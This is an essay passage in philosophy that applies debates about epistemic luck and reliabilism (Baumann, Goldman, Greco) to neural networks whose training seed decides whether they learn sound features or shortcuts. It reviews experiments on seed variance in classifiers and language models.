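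A real case supports the same conclusion. Richard Feldman, following Oliver Sacks, describes twins with severe cognitive disabilities who could apparently see that 111 matches had fallen on the floor without counting them. Feldman thinks they knew how many there were, and that a departure from their design plan enabled them to know it. Plantinga isn't sure that they had the concept of 111, since they seemed not to understand multiplication. But he also says that if he had watched them get such things right a hundred times, he wouldn't assume that their faculties were malfunctioning. He suggests that they may have had a slightly different design plan, as Mozart may have had.

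### Must a new ability join older ones?

John Greco has proposed a condition that would separate Truetemp from ordinary perceivers. On his view, a reliable disposition is one of a person's cognitive abilities only if it is *integrated* with the rest of her cognition, meaning it is a stable part of her and works together with her other ways of forming beliefs. Eyesight works together with touch and memory. When a stick looks bent in water, we can feel that it is straight, and we remember that water has this effect. But nothing else in Truetemp's thinking guides or checks the thoughts his device produces.

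Integration can also come later. Suppose Truetemp learns about the operation and spends a month checking his thoughts about the temperature against thermometers. It would then be hard to deny that he can tell the temperature. If he got the device through a clerical error at the hospital, he is just as lucky to have it after the month as before, so his luck wasn't what kept him from knowing at first.

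It is less clear how the condition applies to a network trained in a single run, which has no older abilities. If integration only requires that an ability doesn't clash with others, the network trivially meets the condition, but so do the background network and the program that always outputs that Mars has two moons. If integration requires cooperation with other abilities, a network that can do only one thing trivially fails the condition, whatever its seed.

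A more useful test would look at how the parts of an ability work together. Swampman's faculties all arrived at once, yet they work together as well as Davidson's did, so a new ability doesn't seem to have to join older ones. A network that identifies ducks by shape may combine signs from the bill, the neck and the feet, and so still recognise a duck when grass hides its feet. The program about Mars doesn't combine signs in this way. But a network that relies on the background may combine signs from ripples, reeds and the horizon just as well. This kind of integration can therefore explain why some programs have no real ability, but not why a good seed is better than a bad one.

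### One thermometer in a hundred

An instrument can give someone a right answer by accident in more than one way. Pritchard describes a man called Mathema who multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and gets the right answer, 156, although the calculator is broken and gives random answers. He would probably have got a wrong answer to the next sum. In Baumann's version of a case by Goldman, a man who wants to take a friend's temperature picks a thermometer from a basket of 100. Unknown to him, only one of them works. He happens to pick that one, and correctly reads 104°F. This thermometer would be right about anyone's temperature, so the only accident is that he picked it.

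Baumann says that Goldman and almost everybody else would deny that the man knows his friend's temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's 1986 theory combines *global* reliability, across a method's many uses, with *local* reliability, in situations close to the actual one. In the wording Plantinga quotes, local reliability fails if there is a relevant alternative in which the belief would be false "but the process used would cause S to believe p anyway". The working thermometer would have shown a lower figure if the friend had been well, so denying that the man knows makes sense only if picking a thermometer is part of the process.

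Baumann accepts that we can describe the method either as using a working thermometer or as picking a thermometer at random, and he thinks the facts don't force us to choose between these descriptions. He concludes that luck is relative to what we take as given. A true belief is lucky relative to certain conditions if the probability of forming a true belief on that question under those conditions is low. The probability of a right answer about a duck on a lawn is 100% given the shape network, but 30% given a seed that nobody has chosen for a reason. Both figures are correct, and on Baumann's account neither is the single correct measure of whether the answer was lucky.

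Baumann then continues the story. The man takes his friend to hospital, where doctors discover a rare viral infection and treat it in time. Months later, the friend tells everyone at a party that he would be dead if the man hadn't known about his temperature. Baumann thinks we would now say the man knew. This is doubtful, because a true belief that wasn't knowledge would have got the friend to hospital just as quickly. The friend could just as naturally have said "noticed" or "been right about" instead of "known about", and most people at a party would not ask about the other 99 thermometers.

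### A watch set by a stopped clock

Baumann's main argument for lucky knowledge is a series of cases that starts with Russell's stopped clock. A woman looks at the clock when it happens to show the right time, 12:15, and sets her watch by it. Two minutes later, she correctly believes from her watch that it is 12:17. Baumann agrees that she doesn't know the time, since the watch only passes on her lucky reading of the clock.

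In the later cases the watch is an excellent one and more time has passed:

- A year after setting her Swiss watch by the stopped clock, the owner reads the correct time from it. She has consulted it often.
- In another version she has often taken the watch out to admire it, but after a year she reads the time from it for the first time.
- A watchmaker sets a new watch by the stopped clock and puts it in a display with eight others that he set while the clock was still running. A customer buys it an hour later as a birthday present. The next morning, the person who received it reads it for the first time and correctly believes that it is 7:30.

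Baumann thinks all three people know the time, although he finds the second case less clear than the first. He thinks they are still lucky, too. Someone who won a lottery ten years ago and has had no other income is still lucky to be rich, and time doesn't change how the watch came to be right. His explanation is that we judge luck by its origin, but judge knowledge more by abilities and performance over time. Different facts also stand out in different cases. In the two-minute case it is the stopped clock, and in the others it is the quality of the watch.

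The appeal to performance isn't convincing. The owner who only admired her watch has no track record of reading the time from it, and neither does the person with the birthday present. The watch's own correct readings all depend on one setting. If the watchmaker had looked at the stopped clock ten minutes later, the watch would have been ten minutes slow ever since, however well it ran. A year of accurate running shows that a watch keeps time, but it doesn't show that someone set it correctly.

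Baumann considers the objection that after a year the owner is no longer lucky, because she would have noticed if the watch had been wrong. He replies that she would have noticed only a large error, and her belief is about the exact minute. This defends his claim that she is lucky, but it also means that her experience with the watch gives little support to her belief about the exact minute. A perfect validation score has the same limitation.

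The facts that stand out may explain why we *say* that the owner knows, but we could be wrong. Baumann answers that how people use a word determines what it means, and that most speakers could hardly be wrong about it. His answer would be stronger if he had evidence of what most speakers say, but he reports his own impressions and remarks that one would have to put the less clear case to a representative sample of English speakers.

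Baumann also applies the idea to reasoning. In his example, a mathematician believes two truths about numbers only by luck, builds a long and correct proof on them, and has forgotten them by the time he reaches an important theorem. Baumann finds it implausible to deny that the mathematician knows the theorem. But if the two initial beliefs had been false, the same skill could have led him to a false conclusion. An ornithologist who compiles a careful census from the labels of an untested classifier is in a similar position, because her care with the figures does not check the labels.

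Baumann concedes that if we judged luck and knowledge relative to the same conditions, there could be no lucky knowledge. The watch owner in his example is lucky relative to the stopped clock, and knows the time relative to a watch that is now right and runs well. This is close to the capacity view, which separates luck in acquiring an ability from luck in using it. But a defender of that view can't easily use the watches as support, since the same distinction can be drawn two minutes after the watch is set, when even Baumann says that the woman doesn't know the time.

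### How reliable is the source of the method?

Goldman takes origins into account more systematically. He distinguishes basic psychological processes from methods that people learn, such as reading a thermometer or doing long division. He proposes that a method must be both reliable and acquired in a reliable way. A way of acquiring methods has *second-order reliability* if a large enough share of the methods it yields are reliable. Buying a thermometer from a pharmacy meets this condition, but drawing one from the basket does not, because only one draw in 100 yields a thermometer that works.

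This explains the birthday present fairly well, because watchmakers' clocks rarely stop and a watch set by one is nearly always good. But setting a watch by a public clock is also usually a good policy, and the woman who does so still doesn't know that it is 12:17. So a reliable source is not enough for knowledge, even if it is necessary.

For a classifier, the source is the training procedure, and its second-order reliability depends on what we count as a good network:

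| What makes a network good | Good networks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| at least 90% accuracy in deployment | 100 |
| using the sound feature, the bird's shape | 30 |

If we judge classifiers by accuracy, training is a reliable source of them, since even the background networks score 95%. By that standard, a user who happens to have a shape network has a reliable method from a reliable source. Its answer about the duck is also sensitive, so she seems to meet all of Goldman's conditions. If we instead judge classifiers by whether they use sound features, she is much closer to the man with the basket.

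Reliabilists judge a method by how often it gives true beliefs, which depends on the range of cases considered. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers a user who can't see a picture and believes an AI system's description of it. Good systems often score above 90% on validation pictures. But in one study he cites, which rotated vehicles into unusual positions, a model misclassified 97% of the possible poses, and another system classified a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. He argues that virtually every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs, although people can plainly get justified beliefs from some of them. He therefore proposes measuring reliability only over cases that are similar to the actual input and concern the same kind of belief.

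For the duck on the lawn, the similar cases are presumably other water birds on grass. Only the 30 shape networks are accurate on those, so requiring accuracy gives the same count as requiring sound features. For a duck on a pond, all 100 networks are accurate on similar photos, unless a crow beside the pond counts as similar. So a single training procedure can be a reliable source of answers about one photo and an unreliable source about another.

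A standard of sound features avoids this dependence on the photo, but it is harder to apply to real cases. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that, apart from clear cases of shortcuts, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust. They also discuss *computational reliabilism*, which holds that we are justified in trusting a model if it has a history of correct outputs. Its supporters look for formal checks and benchmarks, tests in varied settings, a record of earlier use, and the trust of experts. In the bird example, all 100 networks would pass a benchmark made from the validation photos, but 70 would fail tests in varied settings if those tests included ducks on lawns.

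### The network's luck and the user's luck

The same lucky seed can threaten the user's knowledge without threatening the network's. The network is like Swampman or the twins, whose unusual origins don't obviously prevent them from knowing things. It recognises the duck by its shape, and it didn't choose its weights, so it couldn't have chosen them badly. The user doesn't recognise the duck herself. She only relies on a classifier, and she would have relied on any of the other 99 in the same way. In this respect she is like the man with the basket.

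Like the man with the basket, Emma didn't choose her source well, since a computer glitch put her in the good historian's class, yet she still seems to know what he taught her. Second-order reliability can explain the difference. Universities mostly hire competent historians, so a student who believes whichever one she gets will usually learn the truth, even if the particular alternative in Emma's case would have misled her, whereas most of the thermometers in the basket don't work. A user handed an untested bird classifier is more like Emma if most of the photos she cares about show birds where one would expect them, and more like the man with the basket if she is asking about ducks on lawns.

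Luck in picking an instrument is separate from the instrument's quality. Suppose a nurse has tested all 100 thermometers in the basket and thrown away the 99 bad ones. The man picks up the same thermometer as before and reads the same temperature. He now seems to know that his friend has a fever, even if he has never heard of the nurse, and the thermometer has not changed. Developers who test their networks before release do for a classifier's user what the nurse does for the man.

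The user can also gather evidence that she has a shape network by recording its answers and later checking them against what the birds really were. The chance that she has one starts at 30%. After 20 random deployment photos without a mistake it is about 54%, since a background network would also get all 20 right about 36% of the time. After 100 photos without a mistake it is almost 99%. The record does for her what Baumann wanted a year of use to do for the watch's owner. It works because about one photo in 20 shows a bird out of place and so tests which feature the network uses, whereas a watch's later readings don't test its first setting unless someone compares them with another clock. If she never learns the right answers, the chance stays at 30% even after 10,000 photos.

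If only one seed in a million were bad, the user of an untested network would be in much the same position as someone who buys a thermometer from a pharmacy.

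## What experiments show about how much the seed decides

The bird example assumed that 30 seeds in 100 give a network that follows shape. Anyone who counts training as part of the method needs to know whether real seeds differ that much. Several groups of researchers have trained the same network repeatedly with different seeds. They were studying how far one can trust a trained network and did not discuss knowledge, but their figures bear on how easily a network could have relied on something else, and on which inputs this makes a difference.

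### One map or two

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small transformer 278 times, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to predict short statements about 5,175 cities. A typical statement gave the distance between two cities, identified only by code numbers. No statement gave a real city's coordinates, so any map of the world the network built had to come from such relations.

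Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, which was to state the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups, and Yang and Park counted an answer as right if it was within 10° of the true angle. A network with a single map of the world can in principle answer both kinds of question, but one with unconnected maps of the Americas and of everywhere else can do well in fine-tuning and still fail on the mixed questions.

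Random guessing would get 6% of the mixed questions right, and always giving the most common angle would get 10%. Networks whose pretraining text never related an American city to a city elsewhere got at most 20%. Yang and Park therefore counted a network as generalising only if it scored above 20.5%. By this measure, 216 of the 278 networks failed. Of the 62 that passed, 47 scored up to 30%, 12 scored between 30% and 40%, and three scored 40% or more, with a highest score of 50%.

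Nobody could have told from the usual figures which kind of network they had. The final pretraining losses, which measure how badly a network predicts the text, were all within 5% of one another. Of the 27 networks with the lowest losses, two were among the 15 best on the mixed questions, about as many as one would expect from picking 27 at random. After fine-tuning, the median network got 89% of the unmixed questions right. Scores on the two kinds of question tended to rise together, but many networks that failed on the mixed questions did very well on the unmixed ones. A network can get the unmixed questions right by using a shortcut, just as it can identify ducks by detecting water if every duck in the validation photos is on water.

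The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data, and got these scores on the mixed questions:

| Tier of the pretrained network | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| 30% to 40% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 20.5% to 30% | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| 20.5% to 30% | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
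| 20.5% to 30% | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| 20.5% or less | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 20.5% or less | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The pretraining seed accounts for about 90% of the variance in these scores. The seven networks span all the tiers, which inflates that share. It fell to 74% when Yang and Park repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen networks and ten fine-tuning seeds each. The tiers are also rough, because each network got its tier from a single fine-tuning run. One network in the table counts as generalising although it usually scores about 13%.

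Yang and Park combined the starting weights of each of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the other nine and trained all 90 combinations from scratch. A run's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. So a good pretraining seed isn't simply a good set of starting weights. If a network's starting weights determine which network it is, as the origin view holds, the same network could easily have turned out good or bad.

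Yang and Park also intervened on the networks' maps, because scores alone would not show that the maps differ. When they fed each city's true coordinates into a network throughout training, its score on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Feeding in coordinates shuffled among the cities left it at 17%. They also trained two networks from the lowest tier to imitate the internal states of one of the three best, and these two reached 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate that network's outputs instead didn't help, even though their outputs then agreed more closely with its outputs.

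This is good evidence that the seed can determine what a network has inside it, and that the network's ordinary outputs may not reveal this. But none of the 278 networks is much like the shape network. Even the best one, whose seed made it better than the others, gets about half the mixed questions wrong, so even the capacity view gives little reason to think it knows those angles.

Real language models show smaller differences of the same kind. The Pythia family of language models includes ten public pretraining runs at each of two small sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, and the runs at each size differ only in seed. Yang and Park cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who studied fifty pretraining runs, as evidence that such runs typically reach similar losses and similar scores on other tasks. Yang and Park fine-tuned the models on texts about invented people, which stated each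 person's city and each city's country. They then tested whether the models could name a person's country in 160 cases where the texts had never stated it. The smaller models got between 21% and 32% right, and the larger ones between 30% and 54%.

Which seed counted as lucky depended partly on the fine-tuning method. One of the larger models scored only 30% with ordinary fine-tuning. With a penalty that kept its internal states from changing quickly, it scored 48%, the highest of the ten. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the differences between seeds persist in much larger models, which would be very expensive to pretrain many times.

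### Sentences built from the same words

An older experiment contrasts a sound feature with a shortcut more clearly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final part and the order of the training examples.

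A network can do well on the training data by predicting that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This shortcut fails with "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but don't imply each other. The reliable feature is grammar, which determines who visited whom.

On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the second sentence swapped subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would get half of these right, so a score near zero means that a network almost always used the shortcut. Every network got at least 93% right when the words overlapped and the second sentence did follow, so the better networks can't have scored higher on the swapped pairs just by answering "does not follow" more often. They must have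 used grammar to some extent.

The seed hardly mattered on some sentence pairs, because every network got almost all of them wrong. For example, "the senators helped the managers" does not follow from "the senators were helped by the managers", but no network got more than 4% of such pairs right.

Later work suggests that the 100 networks fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found nearly the same two groups whether they sorted the networks by success on the difficult pairs with overlapping words or by where their weights lie. Each group has its own basin, a region of weights with low error, and the error is higher between the basins. If so, one could presumably alter a good network's weights slightly without making it a bad one, although another seed could easily have led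 to the other basin. How close the network is to relying on the shortcut then depends on whether one compares weights or seeds.

McCoy and colleagues also counted how many of their 100 networks got each of 9,815 ordinary examples right. All the networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. The seed therefore makes a difference to the other 2,763, or 28%, on a test where the overall scores hardly vary. A typical network gets about 8,250 examples right, and roughly a fifth of those are examples that at least one other network gets wrong. If reruns are close worlds and knowledge requires strong safety, the network's correct answers to that fifth are not knowledge. Weak safety would exclude only the answers that many reruns get wrong.

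How much the seed decides also depends on the type of network. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that resembles the bird example, because its artificial training data fitted two rules equally well. The researchers trained each of six types of network 100 times. Some types consistently settled on the same rule. With others, some runs produced a strong bias toward one rule and some produced a strong bias toward the other.

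### Photos, eyes and squiggles

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, look for such differences in several fields. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where using a shortcut improves performance on the data. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely heavily on the ink. Reruns would probably share that fault, so changing the seed would do little to fix it.

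D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two networks gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet photos on average, and to 16% of the ordinary photos. When two networks disagreed, both could be wrong, and on ObjectNet they often were.

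The medical results are more mixed. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test, and sampling noise does not easily explain this. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types that D'Amour and colleagues checked. None of these results shows which features the networks use. A network that does badly on pixelated photos may rely on fine detail, but fine detail can be a sound guide to what an object is.

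Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) describe the nearest real counterparts of the shape network in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to classify two objects in an image as the same or different, and they report that only the order of the data differed between reruns. One type of network, trained on squiggles (random closed outlines), was tested on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photos of real objects. It got nearly everything right with four of the five seeds and did much worse with the fifth. Another type, trained on handwritten characters, scored above 80% on the other kinds of object with three seeds and much lower with two.

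The good squiggle networks have an ability that carries over almost perfectly to objects unlike any in their fine-tuning data, and they might have lacked it if they had seen the same images in another order. But five runs are too few to show how common bad seeds are. At the 95% confidence level, one bad run in five is compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 70%. Most combinations of network and training images also did not split so cleanly into good and bad runs.

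### Lucky scores and lucky answers

A seed can also look lucky without producing a better network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times to sort small photos into ten classes. After full training, the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan split the test photos into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage came mostly from which photos they were tested on. Jordan estimates that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of such photos would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 points.

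Jordan found two exceptions. The first is unstable training. Fine-tuning a larger version of BERT, for example, produced networks that really differed in quality. The second is a test set that differs from the training data. The accuracy of networks trained to recognise objects in photos varied more than seven times as much on sketches as on new photos. The results of McCoy and colleagues and of Yang and Park fall under this second exception, so they are compatible with Jordan's. In the bird example, too, all 100 networks are equally good on photos like those they trained on.

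Even when no run is better overall, the seed determines many individual answers. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the runs got one particular photo right and 60.7% got another right. Both photos were right in 21.83% of the runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Only five pairs of photos in the whole test set differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

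The shape network's luck is different, because that network recognises both the duck and the gull on the lawn by the same ability. Here, a run that gets Jordan's first photo right is no more likely than the others to get the second right. Any further ability it has that the unsuccessful runs lack seems to make little difference to other photos. All the runs can sort such photos, since they average 94%, but their shared ability usually fails on the first photo. A run that succeeds is more like a skilled archer who hits a target too distant to hit reliably than like the woman whose brain the bullet missed. The capacity view therefore gives less reason to credit the run with knowledge. One could test whether the success is a fluke by moving the object slightly in the photo and seeing whether the answer stays right.

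Jordan's explanation of the varying scores uses a regularity that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. Among photos that 30% to 40% of reruns label "cat", roughly 30% to 40% do show cats. So for photos like the training ones, the share of reruns that give an answer is a fair guide to its probability. This fails for birds out of place. When the 100 bird networks split exactly 70 to 30 on one of those photos, the majority is always wrong.

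### Steady scores and changing features

Two studies from 2026 found little variation between seeds, but neither shows that every seed leads to the same features.

Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, fine-tuned a language model with ten different seeds to detect metaphorical verbs, as in "the committee absorbed the cost". They measured success by the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged verbs that are metaphors, with *recall*, the share of metaphors that the model flags. The F1 scores all lay between 0.706 and 0.734, and Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that training is robust to the choice of seed. But two seeds with nearly the same score differed in precision and recall. One had a precision of 0.760 and a recall of 0.667, and the other had a precision of 0.674 and a recall of 0.763. The second model finds more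 metaphors but raises more false alarms. The two models must therefore classify some verbs differently, though they may still rely on the same features, since the second may simply flag verbs more readily.

Kurtyigit and colleagues then asked whether a model relies on the sentence around the verb or on what it has learned about that particular verb. They took seed 42, which had the median score, and trained a model on data without 30 chosen verbs. Its F1 score was 0.817 on verbs that remained in its training data and 0.672 on the excluded ones, and it did about as well on the excluded verbs when given only the surrounding sentence. They infer that it generalises mainly from context. The steady F1 scores of the ten earlier models don't show that models trained from other seeds rely on the same features.

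*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tests whether chest X-ray classifiers withstand distorted images. A classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random image with a disease above a random image without that disease. Mansur and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of four classifiers with three more seeds each. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds was at most 0.001 for two classifiers, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. However, the researchers had frozen the large pretrained part of each classifier, so the new seeds affected only a small part on top of it. Most of what the classifiers could detect in an X-ray was already fixed. The scores also average over 14 diseases and five kinds of distortion, so a seed that helps with one disease and harms another might not change them.

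Average accuracy can thus stay the same across seeds while the errors move to other inputs. Even classifiers that give identical answers may use different features, if the sound feature and the shortcut agree on every test input. And if every seed leads to the same feature, that feature may still be a shortcut, such as the ink marks.

Networks can also give the same answers while working differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained networks on a form of addition in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. Small changes, including to the starting weights, led to different algorithms for the same sum. If two such algorithms are always right, the seed determines how the network reaches its answer but not whether the answer is true. The seed's influence would then pose no problem on the veritic view, as with Vandenburgh's model that calculates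 with an irrelevant number.

### What one would have to count

To apply the dispute about lucky seeds to a real classifier, we need two figures that an average score doesn't supply. The first is the share of reruns that use the sound feature. To find it, we need tests that change one feature and leave the other alone, for instance by cutting a duck out of a photo of a pond and pasting it onto a photo of a lawn. D'Amour and colleagues call tests that compare a network's answers before and after such a change *contrastive*.

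The share of networks that count as generalising may depend on the cutoff, because real networks often rely on a feature only to some extent. In Yang and Park's experiment, 62 of the 278 networks count as generalising if the cutoff is 20.5%, but only 15 (5.4%) do if it is 30%. Because the number of runs is limited, the true share for all possible seeds at the 30% cutoff could reasonably be anywhere between about 3% and 9%.

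The second figure is the share of reruns that are right on each input. If training is part of the method, this figure bears most directly on whether an answer is safe, and the first figure doesn't determine it. In the bird example, 30% of the networks use the sound feature, but all of them are right about the gull over the sea. On Jordan's first photo, 36.2% of the runs are right, though no known feature separates them from the rest.

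Both figures also depend on which seed one varies. If a company downloads one of Yang and Park's best or worst pretrained networks and only fine-tunes it, changing the fine-tuning seed will make little difference. A company that does its own pretraining could easily have ended up with either kind of network. But fine-tuning seeds can also matter, since the 100 BERT networks all began from the same pretrained weights and still differed widely on swapped sentences.

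McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 networks, so anyone can now obtain the second figure by giving every network the same swapped sentences and counting, for each pair, how many answer correctly.
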